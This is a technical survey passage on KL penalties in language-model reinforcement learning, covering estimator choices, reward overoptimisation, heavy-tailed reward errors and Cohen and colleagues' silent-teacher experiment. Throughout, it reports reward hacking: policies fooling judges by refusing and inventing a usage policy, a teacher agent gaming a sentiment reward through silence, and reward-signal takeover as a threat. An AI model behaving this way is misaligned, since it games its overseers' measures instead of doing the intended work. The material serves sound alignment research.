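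Researchers often call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it can settle on one peak of a distribution and ignore the others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to this behavior and adds a term that spreads probability across the good answers in each sampled group. But GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the reverse KL behaves this way when the model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A language model can represent both peaks, so they think the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the KL.

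*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directions by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. The model was tested on the BIRD query benchmark, which matches the training data, and on two unfamiliar kinds of task: the Spider query benchmark and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The last column averages the share of mathematics problems solved within 8, 16 or 64 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

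| Penalty | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| None | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL on mastered problems | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On BIRD, the reverse KL recovered about half of the loss measured over 16 attempts, which is consistent with both sides of the dispute. On mathematics, it did worse than no penalty. The forward KL preserved much more performance on the unfamiliar tasks, but the two penalties differed in more than direction. Li, Zhou and colleagues applied the forward KL only to problems that the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts, using correct answers sampled before training. It therefore trained the model to keep producing its own correct answers and put no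 penalty on harder problems.

Using a compromise between the two directions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on every problem raised the BIRD score in 16 attempts to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model's score. But it lowered the score in one attempt to 57.4%, below the score from training without a penalty. The path-finding experiment showed a similar trade-off.

Other results favour the reverse KL. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), it outperformed the forward KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning tends to forget less than supervised fine-tuning because the reverse KL can move probability to a new peak without disturbing an old one. The losses on Spider and mathematics show that models can still forget a substantial amount.

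### Seeking familiar situations

In a task with several turns, a KL penalty can affect which situations an agent tries to reach. If the return includes future penalties, the agent gets more value from situations where the reference model already does what the reward favours. This conclusion is derived from the objective and is not an experimental result.

Suppose an agent chooses between two situations, and the reference picks each half the time. One action in each situation earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The reference takes that action 90% of the time in the familiar situation and 1% of the time in the unfamiliar one. Under the best policy, a situation is worth

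β log Σₐ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

With β = 0.1, the familiar situation is worth 0.99 and the unfamiliar one 0.54. The best policy chooses the familiar one about 99% of the time, although both give the same reward. Even if the reward in the unfamiliar situation were 1.4 instead of 1, the best policy would still choose the familiar one 62% of the time.

A customer-service model trained this way could gain by steering a conversation towards a kind of request that the reference model already handles in the way the reward favours, even if another kind would serve the customer better. The incentive grows with β and disappears if the reference model is equally close to the rewarded behaviour on both kinds of request.

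The model's preference also depends on whether training counts later penalties when it updates earlier choices. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the common method of adding a separate penalty for each token to the loss ignores a token's effect on later KL. With this method, the agent in the example would choose the familiar situation only about 51% of the time. The difference between counting and ignoring later penalties is like that between an entropy reward and an entropy cost. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* puts the later penalties back, so it could restore the incentive to seek familiar situations in a task with several turns.

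### How the code changes the penalty

Two estimators of the KL divergence from sampled tokens are common:

- K1 = log(π/π₀)
- K3 = π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π)

Suppose the policy gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, while the reference gives them 1% and 99%. K1 is 3.91 when the policy samples the first token and −0.68 when it samples the second. K3 is 2.93 and 0.30, respectively. Both average 1.61, the true reverse KL, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

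A KL estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong training signal. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. In the second case, the reference model's probability drops out of K1's gradient because it is fixed. This leaves only the gradient of the sampled token's log probability, which averages to zero, so K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating K3 gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL.

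*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator and placement | What it penalises on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL, for a single choice | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
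| K3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

The third row follows from the average update for a single choice. Subtracting the forward KL from the penalty rewards the policy for abandoning what the reference does. This may explain the collapses, though Shah and colleagues attribute them to the estimator's high bias and variance.

K1 in the reward gave better final models than K3 in the loss, the other stable version. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

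This advantage may come partly from the strength of the penalty, because the same β doesn't restrain a model equally under the two versions, and lower values of β gave better results with both. Tang and Munos instead plotted training reward against the KL divergence that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had reached, and found that the two versions looked about the same. They suggest that this was because the policy had stayed close to its reference, where the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a very different 70-billion-parameter one, using K3 in the loss made little progress, while using a correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

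### What current recipes do with the penalty

RLHF with PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, popularized putting the K3 estimator in the loss instead. A run described as "GRPO with a KL penalty" may therefore be penalizing the forward KL, even if its designers meant to use the reverse.

Some published recipes for reasoning models now weaken, move or drop the penalty:

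| Recipe | Treatment of the penalty | Reason or reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, an open-source recipe from 2025 | No penalty | Lets the policy move freely away from the reference |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Penalty only on problems already mastered | Preserves old skills while leaving hard problems free for exploration |
| SAGE | Penalty with a reshaped reference | Makes room for less common strategies |
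| RPG | Corrected penalty with regular updates to the reference | Stable training |

*SAGE* keeps the penalty because removing it can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward. It changes the reference during reasoning, using signals such as the model's own uncertainty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPG and derives the weights needed for a correct gradient when training on text from an older version of the model. On two AIME mathematics competitions, RPG improved accuracy by up to 6 percentage points over DAPO. RPG also changes how updates are clipped, so the gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

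The penalty can also stabilise training when the model learns from outdated samples, as often happens in large runs that generate text and update the model in parallel. Shah and colleagues found that training was unstable without a penalty, and that using either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, with β at only 0.005, prevented this. They note that regularly resetting the reference can close the remaining performance gap between training with and without KL.

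Resetting the reference to the current policy weakens the penalty over time. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same result as one round at β = 0.01.

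## Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

A KL penalty prevents reward hacking only when the errors in the proxy reward are independent of true quality and very large errors are rare enough. Optimising the proxy then also improves the responses. If the errors are largest on bad responses, the penalty only limits how far the policy moves towards those responses, and designers have to set its strength correctly. If very large errors are too common, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL penalty and no gain in quality.

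### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold scores of its responses.

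They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, but its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

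Here α and β are fitted constants, not the coefficients of an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value when the KL is 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger distance.

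Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given number of nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under different methods.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping training sooner would have. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

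### What later work confirmed and revised

A penalty that acts like early stopping can still be useful, because designers seldom know when to stop training. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. When they raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell, but a judge model preferred the policy's responses more often. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result, because they compared policies at the same KL divergence, whereas Fu and colleagues compared them after the same amount of training.

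Other results are mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge and scored it with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Reward hacking was similar at KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tuned the strength of each method it compared and found that a KL penalty worked reasonably well. Penalising large gradients worked better in most cases, especially when the reward model was weak.

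The gold score can also mislead. When Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that reason before scoring, the policies also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b. They did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note that the refusal was correct. A high gold score is evidence of quality only if the policy hasn't found a weakness both judges share.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. As the KL divergence grows, these methods' win rates rise and then fall in the same way, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit.

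Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the bound. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.69 nats of extra budget, and a hundred times as much data justifies 4.6.

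Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and they leave policy training to future work.

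### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results when the reward is wrong. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. The answer depends on how fast the probability of very large values shrinks. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every c > 0. For example, a distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability is x⁻² for large x, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

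Their first theorem says that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy meets both. Suppose a reward above t has probability t⁻² under the reference. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and keeps everything else in proportion. Each of those rewards is worth at least t, so the mean reward rises by about 10 or more. The main part of the KL cost is

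(10/t) × log[(10/t) / t⁻²] = (10/t) log(10t)

For t = 1,000 this is 0.092 nats, and the other probabilities fall slightly, which reduces the total to 0.082 nats. The table compares this with a tail in which a reward above t has probability e⁻ᵗ.

| t | New probability of a reward above t | KL cost, tail t⁻² | KL cost, tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
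| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with less and less KL by shifting probability to rarer and larger rewards. With the exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which cancels this reduction. The smallest KL that gives a gain of 10 is then 7.6 nats, reached by shifting the whole distribution towards higher rewards.

A second theorem shows that, for any light-tailed distribution, gains in the mean go to zero as the KL divergence does. Together, the theorems describe what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If true utility is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their true utility stays at the reference policy's level. A third theorem extends the result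 from reward distributions to language models that write one token at a time.

When the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, no policy is optimal under a KL penalty, because another one always scores higher. The formula for the best policy can't be used because it divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, which is infinite at every β.

These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. In the last row of the table, the reference produces the rewarded responses once in a trillion attempts, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples would probably never generate one. A real language model also has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum. In practice, the risk depends on whether the rewards look heavy-tailed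 over the range that training can reach.

### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true utility V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, if V and X are normal with variances 1 and s², the best policy under a penalty of strength β raises average true utility by 1/β and average error by s²/β, so true utility keeps rising as the penalty weakens. With s = 1 and β = 0.5, the proxy rises by 4, half of which is error, and the KL divergence is 4 nats.

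If this described RLHF, there would be no overoptimisation, and designers could make the penalty as weak as they liked. But the independence assumption rules out errors that are correlated with bad responses. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response 89% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the best policy for each β.

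| β | Good response | Exploit | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 1% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 15% | 2.5% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 22% | 6% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 68% | 2.9 | 1.60 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | over 99.9% | 4.6 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

This has the same shape as the measured curves, even though no reward is above 2 and the tails are extremely light. A penalty of about 1 improves the policy modestly, but a penalty of 0.3 leaves it worse than the reference. The designers cannot tell from the proxy reward which penalty helps and which harms.

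Errors in a proxy reward can cause trouble even if they average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has variance 4 when utility is within 1 of its mean, and is zero otherwise. A proxy reward above 5 then almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large positive error, which has a probability of about 0.5%. The probability of a response whose true utility is above 5 is only 3 in 10 million. Kwa and colleagues say that selecting for ever higher proxy rewards brings true utility back to its mean. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1 rather than 0, but true utility stops improving in either case.

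### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues also looked at two open reward models: Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random strings was ambiguous, but a language model seldom writes such strings.

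Random samples reveal little about extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found had a reward of only about 2.2, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, whereas the theorem describes a large gain for little KL divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the researchers measured the reward rather than its error. Since the reward models looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues attribute the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured mainly to dependence between error and quality.

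Rewards can become heavier-tailed when a policy learns to exploit the reward model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model received the policy's token IDs directly, without the prompt and without conversion to text, so strings that would read as nonsense could receive high rewards. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than a normal distribution's. As the KL divergence grew, the reward from the exploited model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

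This shows that optimisation can change the tail that earlier tests measured on ordinary text. It doesn't show that the tail was heavy in the theorem's sense, because an exponential tail is also heavier than a normal one, but a KL penalty can handle it. The set-up was also more favourable to an attacker than ordinary RLHF, in which the reward model reads the prompt and the decoded response.

### Rényi and chi-squared penalties

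The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀, so it charges little for a response that has become vastly more likely but is still rare. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, its contribution to the KL average is log 1,000, or 6.9, while its contribution to the chi-squared average is 999. The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α, which is unrelated to the entropy coefficient:

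D_α(π‖π₀) = log E[(π/π₀)^(α−1)] / (α − 1)

The average is over the trained policy's responses. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²).

In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 for every t in the table, so aiming at rarer rewards no longer reduces the divergence needed for the same gain. More generally, the gain in mean reward can't exceed the reward's standard deviation times √χ². This bound requires the reward to have finite variance, so it doesn't cover a tail of exactly t⁻². Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the gain when the Rényi divergence is capped. Their result covers some heavy tails, but it also excludes power laws such as t⁻².

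A Rényi budget of order 2 also changes the form of the best policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by how far its reward exceeds a threshold and drops responses below the threshold. The multiplier for a response 10 points above the threshold is ten times the multiplier for a response 1 point above. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would be e⁹, or about 8,100, times as large.

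Zhang and colleagues compared KL and Rényi penalties in the attack described above and in ordinary RLHF with rewards that they made heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. The score from the independent reward model rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. But they used a coefficient of 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergence for orders above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The same coefficient therefore makes the Rényi penalty stronger, so some of the benefit may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

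For learning from preference data, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves a guarantee for a method based on the chi-squared divergence. The bound compares the trained policy with any other policy, and it is tight only if the reference policy already covers that other policy's responses well. The chi-squared penalty strongly discourages making rare responses common, whether they are exploits or real improvements. Raising a response's probability from 1% to 50% adds 1.61 nats of KL divergence but 24 units of chi-squared divergence.

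### Penalising the states an agent reaches

In a task with many steps, small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. An average KL divergence of 0.001 nats per step looks negligible, but adds up to 5 nats over 5,000 steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

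They propose penalising the difference in occupancy, which is how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Their theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r over the reference policy's behaviour. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the reference, it says

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, and the theorem no longer rules out harm. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

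The table shows the median true reward over five runs in each of five tasks. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
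| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

The usual KL penalty on actions prevented the disasters in every task. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, it did so by keeping the policy's performance close to the reference's, while the occupancy penalties allowed a real improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better there, but the difference was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

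Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at its best coefficient, which they found by measuring true reward, something designers usually can't measure. An occupancy penalty is also harder to compute, because a second network must learn to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a KL penalty to occupancy instead of actions doesn't protect against heavy tails.

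### Bounded rewards

Designers can also limit the reward to a fixed range. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy's average reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.0002 nats allows a gain of at most 0.01. This rules out the catastrophic case for any distribution of errors.

Fu and colleagues passed the difference between the policy's reward and a reference response's reward through a sigmoid, a function that rises steeply around zero and flattens towards 1. They trained each version for one pass through the data with a KL coefficient of 0.005. A judge then compared the trained versions with the starting model, correcting for length.

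| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference response | 70.8% |

Clipping failed even though it limits the reward, perhaps because the limits can rise with the mean. The sigmoid mainly kept quality high for longer, which made the choice of stopping point less critical. It barely improved a run's best checkpoint, and it helped less with GRPO and with a Qwen model that was already stable.

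Bounding the reward doesn't correct its ranking if it places an exploit above a good response, as the three-response example shows. It can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose rare huge gains and losses are real. If its rewards were clipped, the agent would have no reason to take the full size of those gains and losses into account.

### When a KL penalty is enough

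A KL penalty is enough to prevent reward hacking when errors in the reward are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. Random noise in human labels may nearly meet these conditions, but a reward model's bias toward long or flattering answers doesn't. When light-tailed errors do depend on quality, the penalty works only within a range of strengths, and finding that range requires an independent measure of quality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing it. For heavy-tailed errors, no positive coefficient is safe in theory, so designers need a bounded reward or a penalty that grows faster than KL with the probability ratio.

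In RLVR, a checker can also accept some wrong answers along with the right ones. Both earn the same reward, so a KL penalty keeps them in the same ratio as in the reference policy. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little or no penalty reduced the share of exploits among accepted answers. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that reduction, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Under other settings, training without a penalty raised the share of exploits from 5% to 100%, so a pull towards the reference's ratio would have helped. How well the penalty works against this kind of error therefore depends on the mix of answers the reference already gives.

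## Why can a small KL budget permit behaviour the reference almost never shows?

Most of the KL divergence from an unusual course of action comes when the policy starts it, so a budget that looks tiny per token can be enough to redirect a whole conversation. The reference gives bad behaviour some probability because its training data doesn't fully determine what people would do in a new situation, and a model trained to imitate them therefore leaves some probability on things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that reinforcement learning can find this leftover probability and amplify it. This weakness is in the reference, so the problem can arise without the heavy-tailed reward errors described in the previous section.

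### The price of a rare behaviour

Suppose the reference shows some behaviour in a fraction p of episodes. A policy that shows it in every episode, and otherwise acts as the reference does in the episodes where the reference shows it, has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1/p), regardless of episode length.

| How often the reference shows the behaviour | Total KL to make it certain | Per token, 256 tokens | Per token, 10,000 tokens |
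|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 148 | 5 nats | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 22,026 | 10 nats | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 485 million | 20 nats | 0.08 | 0.002 |

Small amounts of KL per token add up over a response, so the total is worth watching. If designers hold the average at 0.04 nats per token while responses grow from 256 to 10,000 tokens, the total rises from about 10 nats to 400.

A penalty coefficient has the same weakness as a budget. With β = 0.1, the switch incurs a one-time penalty of 1 unit of reward. If the new behaviour gains 0.02 per reply, it offsets the penalty after 50 replies, and every later reply adds to the net reward.

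Because KL is an average, a policy can also show an even rarer behaviour part of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy could show a behaviour in about 39% of episodes even if the reference shows it in only one in a trillion.

### What an imitator can't rule out

Suppose a clerk replied politely to a million e-mails, none of them in Finnish, and an imitator learns from those replies. The imitator considers two hypotheses. The first, with a prior probability of 99.9%, is that the clerk always replies politely. The second is that the clerk replies politely until an e-mail in Finnish arrives, and then never replies to anything again. Both hypotheses predict the million replies perfectly, so the data don't change their probabilities.

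When the first Finnish e-mail arrives, the imitator assigns silence a probability of 0.1%, so a policy that stays silent uses log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of its KL budget. The imitator then updates as if the clerk had stayed silent, which is possible only under the second hypothesis. From then on it predicts silence with certainty, so the policy can ignore every later e-mail without using any more of the budget.

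Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that a careful imitator has to leave some probability on behaviour its demonstrators would never show, and that an optimiser can raise that probability. In their view, the imitator should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, because Occam's razor favours simple hypotheses. They count policies that earn nearly the maximum reward as simple in one sense, because "do whatever brings the most reward" is a short instruction, even if it is hard to carry out.

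An imitator can be close to the people it imitates and still sometimes do things they never do. Training by prediction makes KL(people‖imitator) small, and that divergence averages over what people do. If people never take an action and the imitator gives it a 1% probability, this adds only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to that divergence. The penalty in reinforcement learning limits KL(policy‖imitator), while designers care about KL(policy‖people). Cohen and colleagues point out that KL(people‖imitator) and KL(policy‖imitator) can both be arbitrarily small while KL(policy‖people) is infinite. In the 1% example, a policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

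### The theorem

The formal result concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that no computer can run exactly. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives each n-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x.

Cohen and colleagues prove that once an event E occurs for the first time, some policy earns an expected reward above any chosen target below the maximum, and its divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life satisfies

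KL(π‖π₀) < K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d bits

whatever the agent goes on to observe. Here π₀ is the imitator, U is the function that scores a whole history, and d is a constant that covers some fixed code. The number c, which is the target multiplied by the probability the model gave to the history so far, lets a search for the policy know when to stop. A bit is 0.69 nats. (The published statement divides the sum by log 2, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports.)

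The proof generalises the clerk example. Any program in the imitator's mixture has a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target and follows it. If Δ is the sum on the right of the bound, the variant is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier data doesn't change this ratio. So when E happens, variants that predict the high-reward policy hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. The imitator then gives each sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it, so the divergence can't exceed Δ bits.

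If the descriptions come to 100 bits, the policy's total KL divergence from the imitator is at most 69 nats, whether it then acts for a hundred steps or a million. It can also copy the imitator while it waits for a suitable event, which adds no KL divergence.

More demonstrations help very little. Their number doesn't appear in the bound, and they only use up simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses time steps as events, since "step 2¹⁰⁰⁰" is easy to describe and has certainly never happened before. An agent might have to wait absurdly long for that event, so the proof gives little indication of how soon a useful one would occur. They offer self-driving cars as a more practical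 case, since unprecedented road conditions keep occurring despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is only about high reward. It becomes a safety problem if nearly maximal reward requires something the designers don't want, such as taking control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues take that premise from other work.

They also do not conclude that KL is the wrong measure. They prove that under a limit on total variation distance, which measures differences in probability rather than ratios, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely. This is true even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. With a limit of 0.1, a policy could give a 10% probability to an action those people never take, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence from them would keep that probability at zero.

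### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a real model by training an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without further training for chat, played the student and was also the reference for the teacher. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

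The researchers first tried the usual per-token KL penalty with PPO. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never got started. They replaced it with a hard KL budget for the whole episode. One output of the policy network chose how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token, and the program mixed the policy with the reference to match that amount. The budget rose from zero to its final value over the first three million training steps. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

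With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Since the reward came once per reply, a long string of empty exchanges could earn more than a few cheerful ones. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more exchanges into the episode. Both changes used KL budget near the start, and after a few silent turns the reference itself gave silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent had too little budget to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of it to make silence more likely and partly succeeded.

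The researchers then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL per token. If behaviour depended on that average, the agents should have acted more normally. But empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first teacher named, with margins of error of up to five points.

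| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The teacher became clearly worse than the model it started from even with a KL budget of 10 nats, which many designers would consider tight for a whole episode.

### How much of the argument the experiment supports

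Cohen and colleagues say they didn't verify in practice that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Silence was probably the best strategy under this reward, and it is simple, but not because it was best. With another reward, the best policy might have been complicated and therefore needed a larger KL budget. The experiment also didn't compare familiar situations with new ones, although the theorem applies only after something unprecedented happens.

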